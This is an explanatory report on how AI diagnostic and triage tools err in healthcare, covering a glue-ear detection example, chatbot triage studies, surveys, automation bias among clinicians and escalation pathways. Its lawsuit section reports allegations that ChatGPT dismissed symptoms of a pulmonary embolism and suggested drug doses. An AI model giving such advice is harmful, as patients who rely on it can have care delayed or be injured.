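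The man was worried for an evening but suffered little other harm. But an emergency doctor who later relied on the same record might have treated him for the wrong illness, or avoided a drug because it seemed to interact badly with medicines he had never taken.

### What missed cases and false alarms do to a child

A missed case does harm mainly by delaying care. In glue ear, fluid behind the eardrum muffles sound, so a young child may hear speech poorly for months while learning to talk. Song and colleagues report that misdiagnosed middle-ear disease can lead to hearing loss and problems with cognitive development. But glue ear often clears by itself, and doctors commonly wait about three months before considering treatment, so a child who recovers in that time may lose nothing through a missed diagnosis. The danger is greater for a child whose hearing loss persists or who already has trouble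 with speech.

A mistaken all-clear can be worse than no test, because it changes how people interpret later signs of a problem. A parent who was worried about a child's hearing may decide that the child is just not listening. A teacher who hears that the child's ears are fine may look for a behavioural problem. The normal result may also lead a doctor to take the parent less seriously at the next visit.

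A false alarm leads to worry and unnecessary care. Song and colleagues mention needless surgery and overuse of antibiotics. According to a figure they cite, 80% of patients with middle-ear disease receive antibiotics. A false alarm from the glue-ear tool would probably not lead straight to an operation, because a surgeon would examine the child first. More likely, the child would join a waiting list and have another test. These extra appointments can delay care for children who do have the disease.

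Anxiety is hard to measure but can be considerable. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet* recounts how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT ten years of data from his watch and received such a dire warning about his heart that he went to his cardiologist. The cardiologist told him he was in excellent health, and a second called the warning "baseless". Fowler could see both specialists quickly. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), a dentist describes patients who arrive already worried about extensive treatment, and sometimes its cost, because a chatbot has commented on a photograph of their teeth.

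In an emergency, a missed case is usually much worse than a false alarm. This is less clear for glue ear, because it is rarely urgent and false alarms can far outnumber missed cases.

### A worked example with 10,000 children

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose clinics test 10,000 children, 2,000 of whom have glue ear, using a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The tool finds 1,800 of the affected children and misses 200. It correctly clears 7,200 of the 8,000 healthy children and raises a false alarm for the other 800.

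The parents of 2,600 children therefore hear that their child has glue ear, but only 1,800 of those results (69%) are right, even though the tool is "90% accurate". Only 200 of the 7,400 all-clears are wrong. A clinic could truthfully tell parents that 97% of its all-clears are right, even though the tool missed one in ten of the children with glue ear.

The positive results become less reliable when the disease is rarer, even if the tool stays the same:

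| Children with glue ear, out of 10,000 | Correctly identified | Missed cases | False alarms | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 800 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 950 | 32% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |

In the bottom row, eleven healthy children get a false alarm for every affected child the tool finds. If a company takes a tool that works well on children with hearing problems and sells it to parents as a routine check, most of the children tested would be healthy, so most of the alarms could be false.

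Not every error in the table leads to harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fluid clears within three months in 120 of the 200 missed children. That leaves 80 with a lasting problem. If the parents of 50 of them notice that something is still wrong and go back, 30 children go without the care they need. The number harmed depends heavily on how many parents go back, which has nothing to do with the tool's accuracy. Clinician review could catch some of the 200 missed cases and 800 false alarms, and a tool that gave no result when a measurement was poor would probably make fewer errors.

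### How well chatbots judge urgency

Advice to wait until Monday is a medical judgement, even if the chatbot giving it doesn't name a disease. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested such judgements by giving ChatGPT Health their 60 case descriptions in 16 variations each, 960 in all. For each one, it had to choose among monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now. Three doctors had decided beforehand which answers were right.

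The service did best on moderately urgent cases. It recommended too much care in 65% of answers about non-urgent cases, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital immediately.

The 52% that attracted wide attention comes from only two medical scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 answers, about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, the service never underrated the urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service recognises classic emergencies but struggles when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. In one asthma answer, it noted an early sign of failing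 breathing but played this down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The service's crisis warnings were also erratic. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the service showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 answers when the description contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal test results, which had no bearing on the danger.

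In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the test itself produced some of the errors. The chatbot had to pick a letter from A to D and couldn't ask questions, whereas a real user can have a conversation with it. They gave their own asthma case to five other AI models. Three of the models each chose the emergency department in between 0 and 6 of 25 attempts when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in ordinary prose. The other two models got it right in both formats.

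But prose answers didn't always do better. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the original study's four emergency descriptions. The models underrated the emergencies 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in prose. In every prose error, the model advised getting care the same day, which the scoring counted as less urgent than going to an emergency department now. This is much safer than advice to wait two days, but it could still be too slow for someone struggling to breathe.

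Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so they can't rule out that it has a particular weakness with asthma. But they show that 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. Neither team observed real patients, who might describe their symptoms badly or ignore good advice.

Newer models still make such errors, and a parent's risk depends partly on which chatbot they use. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 answers to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

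Human staff make errors as well. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses and two older chatbots with doctors who assessed the same patients in a children's emergency setting. The nurses agreed with the doctors 53% of the time, ChatGPT 4o 76% and Grok 3 47%. An AI's error rate means little without the error rate of whoever would otherwise have made the decision, and a parent at home at night may have nobody else to make it.

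### What the lawsuits allege

Several families and patients sued OpenAI in 2026 over medical advice from ChatGPT. Their claims about the advice and its consequences remain allegations until a court decides.

The case closest to a missed diagnosis is a lawsuit filed in July by Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida. According to his complaint, he consulted ChatGPT for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure (Quartz, 2026). He alleges that it repeatedly dismissed his concerns, told him to rest in a recliner, and advised that only another eight to ten episodes would justify seeing a professional. He had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of negligence and of practising medicine without authorisation. To show that the advice harmed him, he would need to establish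 what the chatbot wrote and that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time for it to make a difference.

The other two cases concern advice about drugs, not diagnosis. Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died in May 2025. PPC Land (2026) reports that his parents sued a year later, alleging that ChatGPT had recommended the drug combinations that killed him and that OpenAI had deliberately removed safety measures to keep users engaged. The Yicai report adds that, by the family's account, the chatbot warned him about the risks of mixing drugs but still suggested a dose. The family also says that he drank alcohol. OpenAI denies the allegations, and the case was pending in October 2026. That month, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy filed another wrongful-death suit. Tanatarova reports that she died after tapering off her medication and that her family blames dangerous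 and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT.

Doctors have also described harm that has not led to a lawsuit. One in Henan, China, told Yicai about a man in his thirties who felt tired, lost his appetite and noticed dark urine. Instead of seeing a doctor, he described his symptoms to an AI and bought medicine based on its answer. About two weeks later, his liver enzymes were more than ten times the normal limit and he needed hospital treatment. The doctor thought the medicine carried a risk of liver damage. But tiredness and dark urine can be signs of liver disease, and the man had both before he took the medicine. The medicine may have injured his liver, or the AI's answer may have delayed treatment for a disease he already had.

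### How often people act on AI advice alone

Gallup and the non-profit West Health surveyed 5,660 US adults between October and December 2025. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports that 14% of those who had used AI for health advice in the past 30 days said it had made them skip a visit in that period that they would otherwise have made. Among the same recent users, 11% said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

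Gallup estimates that the 14% represents about 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) estimates that just over 66 million adults have used AI for health advice, and 14% of that is about 9 million. Neither organisation explains the difference, so the percentage is safer to use than the projection.

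Skipping a visit doesn't necessarily cause harm. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the question's wording, which doesn't cover whether the person turned out to need care. Some people who skipped a visit probably had a cold and were right to stay at home. The survey also found that 84% of recent users still saw a health care provider, and that many had practical reasons for turning to AI. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% of recent users said they turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit.

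A survey of 1,007 adults in January 2026 produced a much higher figure. The polling company SSRS carried it out for Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), which reported that 51% "of adults surveyed" had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. It is very unlikely that half of all American adults have done this. Only 49% of adults in a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026) said they used AI chatbots for any purpose, and in *Poll* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, 32% had used one for health information in the past year.

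The 51% therefore almost certainly refers to people who use AI, not to all adults. Even so, it is far above Gallup's 14%, perhaps because Gallup asked only about the past 30 days and only about visits people would otherwise have made. An "important health decision" could also mean anything from stopping a medicine to starting a diet.

Two other surveys asked slightly different questions. KFF found that 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health didn't follow up with a health professional, compared with 58% of those who had asked about their mental health. Many of them may never have planned to see anyone. In June 2026, Pew found that 29% of chatbot users, or about 15% of all adults, used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider. None of these figures separates out parents deciding for a child.

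### Why nobody knows the true rate of harm

Finding the 200 missed cases in the worked example would require retesting all 7,400 children who tested negative. Clinics have little reason to do that. False alarms are easier to find because a child who tests positive usually gets another test.

Even a later test may not show whether the AI tool was wrong. If a child has fluid in the ear three months after an all-clear, the tool may have missed it, or the fluid may have built up since. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving each child a trusted test on the same day as the AI test, but this only measures how often the tool is wrong. To find out how often its errors lead to harm, they would have to follow the children for months and compare them with similar children who had ordinary care. Doctors miss middle-ear disease too, so some of the children a tool misses would have gone undiagnosed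 anyway.

Patients often can't tell when something has gone wrong. The London patient was young, knew he didn't have diabetes, and happened to have a blood test the next day with a nurse who asked about the diabetes. He then requested his full records and spoke to a journalist. The NHS worker who talked to Nolan said many elderly or less literate patients might never have known about the problem. A parent has even less reason to suspect a false "normal" in a child's record, because nothing about it looks strange.

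People may notice an error without recording it as an AI error. If a practice logs a case like the London one as a staff mistake, a later search for harm from AI could miss it. When a parent follows a chatbot's advice at home, there may be no clinic to log the error, and a doctor who sees the child later may not ask where the advice came from. Lawsuits reveal some of these cases, but mostly those in which someone died or nearly died. A child who hears poorly for a winter because of a mistaken all-clear is unlikely to appear in any of these records.

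## How clinician review works, and how many errors it catches

Clinician review prevents harm only when the reviewer notices that a result is wrong. A reviewer can also cause harm by rejecting a correct result. Whether review helps on balance depends on how often each happens, which depends on what the reviewer knows about the patient and how much time they have to think.

### Four forms of review

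In the most demanding arrangement, the clinician judges first. A family doctor, for example, takes the history, looks in the child's ear and records a diagnosis before opening the tool's result. By then the doctor has all the information from the consultation and an opinion that the result can contradict. This takes as long as an ordinary diagnosis, plus the time to settle any disagreement. In a 2026 trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave written cases to 70 American doctors. Those who answered before seeing an AI's analysis spent 688 seconds on each case, about eleven and a half minutes. Those who saw the analysis first spent 631 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

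A clinician who sees the AI's result before examining the patient may have the same information as one who examines first, but is looking for a reason to doubt the result. Someone who reads "85% likelihood of glue ear" before picking up the otoscope will probably look for fluid, and can stop if nothing contradicts the result.

A second reader interprets the same test without knowing the tool's answer. If the reader and the tool disagree, a rule determines what happens next, and often the case goes to a third person. An audiologist in another building might read the glue-ear measurements this way. The audiologist would need time for a full reading and would usually work from the test alone, without seeing the child.

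The two readings also have to be independent, and software can be influenced by an earlier answer, as people can. When the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial analysed a case before the doctor had answered, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of a sample of 29 cases. When it received the doctor's answers along with the case, the figure was 48%, despite instructions to think independently. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

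At sign-off, the clinician sees a finished result, perhaps with a name and date of birth, and approves it. The clinician may have a long list of results to approve, with a few seconds for each, and may never have met the child. Clinicians who supervise conversational tools remotely can end up working this way too.

The glue-ear tool is harder to review than most because few clinicians can read its grid of sound measurements. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor who has only the grid and the word "normal" has no practical way to check the result. Looking in the ear provides separate evidence, though many doctors do not do this reliably.

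### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose a clinic tests N patients, a share p of whom have the disease, with a tool of sensitivity Se. A reviewer catches a share c of the tool's missed cases and wrongly overturns a share w of its correct positive results. Then:

missed cases after review = N × p × [(1 − Se)(1 − c) + Se × w]

In the brackets, (1 − Se)(1 − c) is the share of affected patients whom both the tool and the reviewer miss, and Se × w is the share whom the tool finds but the reviewer sends away.

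In the example of 10,000 children, 2,000 had glue ear and the tool missed 200 of them. If the reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the tool's correct findings (w = 2%), 36 of the 1,800 children whose glue ear the tool found will also be missed.

| Share of the tool's misses caught (c) | Tool's misses that remain | Correct positives overturned | Missed cases after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 36 | 236 |
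| 10% | 180 | 36 | 216 |
| 18% | 164 | 36 | 200 |
| 50% | 100 | 36 | 136 |

Without review, 200 children are missed. Review lowers that number only if the reviewer catches more than 18% of the missed cases. If the reviewer catches 10%, slightly more children are missed than with the tool alone.

Review increases the number of cases detected only if c, the share of the tool's misses that the reviewer catches, exceeds w × Se ÷ (1 − Se), where w is the share of correct positives the reviewer wrongly overturns and Se is the tool's sensitivity. Review can therefore help most when the tool is poor. With 90% sensitivity, c must exceed nine times w. With 98% sensitivity, it must exceed 49 times w, so a reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% of correct positives would have to catch 98% of the misses just to break even. For the first glue-ear model, whose sensitivity was 69%, c need only exceed about 2.2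 times w.

The top row of the table could easily occur in practice. A clinic might check only the positive results, since those lead to referrals, and send out the all-clears unchecked. Reviewers would then see none of the missed cases, and could only add to them by wrongly overruling a correct positive. To catch any of the 200 missed cases, a reviewer has to look through 7,400 all-clears, of which one in 37 is wrong.

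Checking only the positives may still be worthwhile, because it removes false alarms. If the reviewer cancelled half of the 800 false alarms but wrongly overturned 36 correct positives, 400 families would avoid a needless referral and 36 more cases would be missed. Some clinics might accept that trade-off for a condition that often clears by itself, but none would accept it for meningitis.

### Wrong advice about eardrums

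The 2% in this example is an assumption. The closest thing to a measurement for ear disease is the Swedish experiment by Hedman and colleagues. Doctors and medical students classified eardrum images as normal, glue ear or acute infection, first alone and then with invented AI advice. Every image came with the same case history of an 18-month-old boy who'd had earache and a cold for three days. Nobody told the participants that the advice was invented or how accurate it was.

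Their accuracy rose from 67% to 83% when the advice was right and fell to 25% when it was wrong. If each participant counts as a reviewer of the tool, c was therefore about 25% and w about 17%, though w is nearer 22% in the paper's separate count of individual decisions. With c at 25% and w at 17%, the reviewers in the example of 10,000 children would leave 456 missed cases instead of 200.

The participants were right for 64% of the images without the invented advice and 75% with it. The advice alone was right for 86%, so review looks like a success when compared with doctors working without the advice, but not when compared with the advice alone.

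The test conditions were difficult. Participants saw only a still picture for half a minute, while the specialist panel that settled the correct diagnoses also had pressure-test results and clinical data. Unaided, participants recognised only 46% of the images of glue ear. The three images with wrong advice were harder than the rest, which made the errors harder to spot. They included a normal ear as well as diseased ones, so c here covers false alarms too. In a real surgery, clinicians would have other useful information, such as whether the eardrum moves, but they would also have to deal with earwax and children who resist being examined.

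Hedman and colleagues write that the AI's wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors. They base this on a ratio that compares errors with and without the advice in cases of disagreement. But on the three images with wrong advice, the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% to 36%, the largest drop of any group. They were still well ahead of the students, who fell from 35% to 17%. Participants had given 322 correct answers on these images without the AI, and they changed 174 of them to wrong ones after seeing its advice. Their average confidence on these images stayed the same.

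### Automation bias with more time and better information

Doctors with more time and fuller information also follow wrong advice, but less often. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given error-free advice. They chose the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

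The trial does not report separate results for the altered cases, but they can be roughly estimated. If both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, the doctors who received planted errors still found the right diagnosis in 54% to 62% of the altered cases, at least twice the Swedish figure. The doctors had over 12 minutes per case, the full facts in writing, and the option of ignoring the AI.

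Evidence that appears to support an AI's answer can make a reviewer less likely to question it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI's answers with links to its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their errors but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

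When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time. Doctors who thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The groups are small and the doctors themselves judged the support, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a tool is safe because it shows its sources.

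The counts in this study also show what w consists of. They imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions, but that the doctors gave a wrong final answer in 67 of those. In six of the 67, the doctor started with the right answer and switched to a wrong one. In the other 61, the doctor started with a wrong answer and still gave a wrong final answer after seeing the AI's correct one. So a reviewer who judges first can override a tool's correct result by trusting their own earlier mistake.

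A clinician reviewing an AI's diagnosis can make the same mistake as the AI. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI showed pathologists a wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 readings. They reached the right answer in 26 of these, or 22%, and matched the AI's error in 93. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. Automation bias could explain only the other 12, where the pathologist changed a right answer to a wrong one. The same slides were difficult for both the software and the pathologists, and even a conscientious reviewer can catch few errors in such cases.

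An older study of mammograms found a similar range. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

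| Reviewers and task | Right when the tool was wrong (c) | Wrong when the tool was right (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-care doctors and students, eardrum images | 25% | 17% |
| Dermatology doctors, written questions | 34% | 10% |
| Doctors in Pakistan, written cases (estimated) | 54–62% | 10% |
| Pathologists, lung slides | 22% | not available |
| Least experienced radiologists, mammograms | 20% | 20% |
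| Most experienced radiologists, mammograms | 46% | 18% |

None of the reviewers in the table with a known w would have reduced the number of children missed by a tool with 90% sensitivity, because the share of errors they caught was nowhere near nine times the share of correct results they spoiled. The dermatology doctors, the doctors in Pakistan and the most experienced radiologists would all have reduced the number missed by a tool with 69% sensitivity, like the first glue-ear model. Reviewers who improve one version of a tool can therefore make a later, more sensitive version worse.

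These figures mix missed cases with false alarms, and most come from experiments with far more errors than a good tool would make. In the Pakistani trial, half of the advice given to the doctors who received planted errors was wrong. A reviewer who has just approved 36 correct all-clears in a row is probably less alert when checking the 37th, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in routine work.

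It could also be higher, because a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient. In the heart-trace study by Bogun and colleagues, which *Black Box Warning* cites as evidence of automation bias, doctors corrected 76% of the software's false reports, well above any rate in the table. Those doctors could read the trace themselves, and the study looked only at false alarms, which are easier to catch because somebody is about to act on them.

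*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a recent trial in ordinary care, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot wholesale. Researchers tested whether a computer could distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of doctors whose patients hadn't, and it did little better than chance. The notes also did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

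### When the tool is better than its reviewer

Some critics think clinician review is a formality if reviewers approve everything and dangerous if they overrule the AI. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that having a human correct a superior AI is likely to worsen its performance. They relied on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The analysis found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

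The review formula shows why this can happen. When a tool is very accurate, a reviewer has few errors to catch and many correct results that could be wrongly changed. Emanuel and his co-authors also point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. It was also common in the Swedish data, where participants who had misjudged an image still ended up wrong about half the time after the AI gave them the right answer.

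Direct comparisons mostly support the claim that doctors with AI do no better than AI alone. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors scored 75% with conventional resources such as reference works and search engines, 82% when they used the AI after giving an initial answer, and 85% when they used it first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of either group that used it. The gap was wider in an earlier trial, where doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to epocrates.

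HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu, Zhang and colleagues. They found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieved the full benefit of their combined strengths. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately.

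Two of the JAMA essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Their financial interest doesn't make the analysis of 106 experiments wrong. A more serious problem, acknowledged in the essay, is that most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases.

In a simulated case, the AI and the doctor read the same text, written after somebody has questioned the patient, examined them and decided which findings to record. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed this work had been done and did not test it. A reviewer in the room may know that the boy was crying when the nurse took the measurement, or that his mother has noticed him turning up the television. Simulated cases exclude such knowledge by design. They fairly test a remote clinician who signs off results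 from a list, but they probably underestimate a doctor who is with the child.

Some evidence suggests that doctors and AI models can make up for each other's errors. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study that used over 2,000 written cases and 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors. The researchers had five AI models diagnose the same cases, then combined the models' answers with the doctors'. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual doctors, individual models, groups of doctors or groups of models, because doctors and models tended to miss different things. But this was a simulation in which a fixed method merged the answers. No doctor had to read the AI's opinion and decide whether to give up their own, which is the step where doctors went wrong in the other studies.

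A correct diagnosis also doesn't determine what care a patient needs. Gupta mentions a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. Two children with the same fluid behind the eardrum may need different care if one is talking well and the other has hardly begun to speak. A clinician who accepts every diagnosis the tool makes can still be useful in choosing that care.

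For glue ear, the objection is serious when the reviewer is a general practitioner who sees little more than the label, because general practitioners are right only about half the time unaided. It is much weaker when an audiologist or specialist examines the child and can repeat the test, although nobody has measured c or w for that arrangement.

### Loss of skill

The values of c and w can also change as clinicians get used to a tool. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI before and after it was introduced. Scimex, a science news service, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma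 in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

With the drop of six percentage points, about a fifth fewer patients had an adenoma found. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Detection was still lower after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The Hospitalist reports that it fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. But a comparison of two periods cannot rule out other changes between them, such as which patients came or how busy the staff were. The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so if the AI caused the decline, it took only about three months.

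The study measured how well doctors work without the AI, not how well they review its results. The two are connected, because a reviewer has to be able to recognise a growth that the software hasn't marked. In the glue-ear example, a reviewer who went from catching half of the tool's misses to catching 18% would no longer reduce the number of missed cases. The clinic wouldn't notice, since the procedure and the signatures would look the same. The over-reliance that patients worry about could therefore weaken the check they ask for.

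### Which designs have evidence behind them

Some evidence supports having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's output, but less than the practice's popularity suggests. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu reports that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Doctors did too, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. But Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders, and doctors who saw the AI's output first scored nearly nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Liu and colleagues likewise found more benefit when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together.

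These findings are compatible, because if an AI is usually right, people who defer to it will score well on average but also let more of its errors through. Judging before seeing the AI's answer makes sense where a missed error could cause serious harm and the clinician is competent to find it. It doesn't guarantee that clinicians will resist wrong advice, since the Swedish participants had judged every image before they saw the wrong advice. It is also hard to enforce. Even in a supervised one-hour session, six of the 43 doctors whom Everett and colleagues asked to answer first didn't always do so. Software that hides the AI's result until the clinician has entered a diagnosis would remove the temptation to look early.

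The remedy with the most direct evidence is a warning attached to the individual result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other AI models, shown with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the benefit could be much smaller (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure, and the light helps only if the other models don't make the same mistake as the first. There may be no other models that could check the glue-ear tool.

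Explaining the AI's advice to clinicians has not reliably protected them from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and showing them a visual explanation of the advice didn't remove the effect. Training alone is not enough either, as the 20-hour course in Pakistan showed. Seniority seems to help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a small simulation with 20 trainees in breast imaging, in which automation bias was far weaker among the more senior trainees, but it calls for larger studies to confirm a difference that big.

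The evidence for protected time, meaning time reserved only for review, is indirect. The doctors in Pakistan, who had over 12 minutes a case, resisted wrong advice more often than the Swedish participants, who had 30 seconds, but the two experiments differed in almost every other way. *AI Consilium* also mentions a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care and spent longer on them. Reviewers presumably need some time to examine a result, but how much is enough for a glue-ear result is unknown.

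Seeded errors are wrong results that a clinic deliberately adds to the reviewer's list and withdraws before they reach a patient. The trials on automation bias used planted errors to measure how many errors doctors accept, and a clinic could do the same to estimate its own c. The trials didn't test whether seeding errors also keeps reviewers alert. If a reviewer catches 25 of 50 seeded errors, the true rate is probably between 36% and 64%, so a sample of 50 is enough to show that review clears the 18% threshold. The clinic would also need to seed correct positives to find out how many the reviewer rejects.

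Permission to disagree is the least tested of these designs. Everett and colleagues encouraged all their participants to challenge the AI and reminded them that it could be wrong, so their trial has no comparison group without encouragement. A clinician who fears blame for overruling the tool may need more than a reminder. Encouragement could also raise w, because a reviewer who feels freer to reject wrong results will probably reject more correct ones too.

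A clinic could limit that damage by letting the reviewer overrule an all-clear immediately, but cancel a positive result only after a repeat test or a specialist's opinion. In the example of 10,000 children, if those further checks prevented every wrongful cancellation, even a reviewer who caught only a quarter of the tool's misses would reduce them from 200 to 150. But false alarms would increase. If the reviewer wrongly overruled 2% of the correct all-clears, another 144 healthy children would be sent for tests.

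## How escalation pathways pass a case from the tool to a clinician

Reviewers can correct only the results they check, so a clinic that can't check all 10,000 results in the worked example must decide which children will see a clinician and make sure that they do. An escalation pathway is the agreed process for this. It sets out what triggers the transfer, who receives the case, how quickly that person must act, and what happens if nobody does.

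### The parts of a pathway

A nurse in a family doctor's surgery might test a four-year-old and get no result from the tool because the child kept moving. The missing result triggers escalation, and the case should ideally go to a named person or a role that somebody fills every working day. If it goes to a shared inbox, each member of staff may assume that a colleague is dealing with it. The recipient also needs the skill and authority to decide what happens next. An audiologist could repeat the test and check the child's hearing, whereas a receptionist could only book another appointment.

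The time limit depends on the danger. Two weeks might be reasonable after a failed glue-ear test, but a child with a painful swelling behind the ear needs to see a doctor the same day, because it can mean that an infection has spread to the bone. Conversational tools need much shorter limits because the patient is waiting for an answer. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) mentions Alan Health's chatbot Mo, whose every reply a physician has to rate within 15 minutes. If the patient sees a reply before the physician rates it, they could still act on bad advice in the meantime.

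The clinician needs the original measurement, a note of its quality, the child's symptoms and the reason for the escalation. A message with only "glue ear, 85%" leaves out most of what an audiologist would need to disagree with it. The tool can hold back its own answer until the audiologist has recorded an opinion.

A pathway needs a fallback in case the recipient is ill or overloaded. After a set number of days, the software could pass the case to a deputy. The nurse could also give the parent a date by which they should have heard and a number to call if they haven't, so that the family doesn't mistake silence for good news. The case should stay open until somebody confirms that a clinician saw the child, because a record that a letter was sent doesn't show that the family came.

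### What triggers an escalation

Seven kinds of event can start the process, and each leaves some errors untouched.

| Trigger | Example with the glue-ear tool | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Positive finding | The tool reports glue ear | All missed cases |
| Low confidence | The tool's confidence is below the clinic's limit | Errors made with high confidence |
| Unusable input | The probe did not seal the ear canal | Poor measurements that the software accepts |
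| Danger symptom | The parent reports a swelling behind the ear | Symptoms that nobody asks about |
| Disagreement | The tool reports a normal ear, but the doctor sees fluid | Errors that both make |
| Request | The parent still thinks the child can't hear | Families who trust the result or don't know they can ask |
| System failure | The software crashes before giving a result | Failures that nobody notices |

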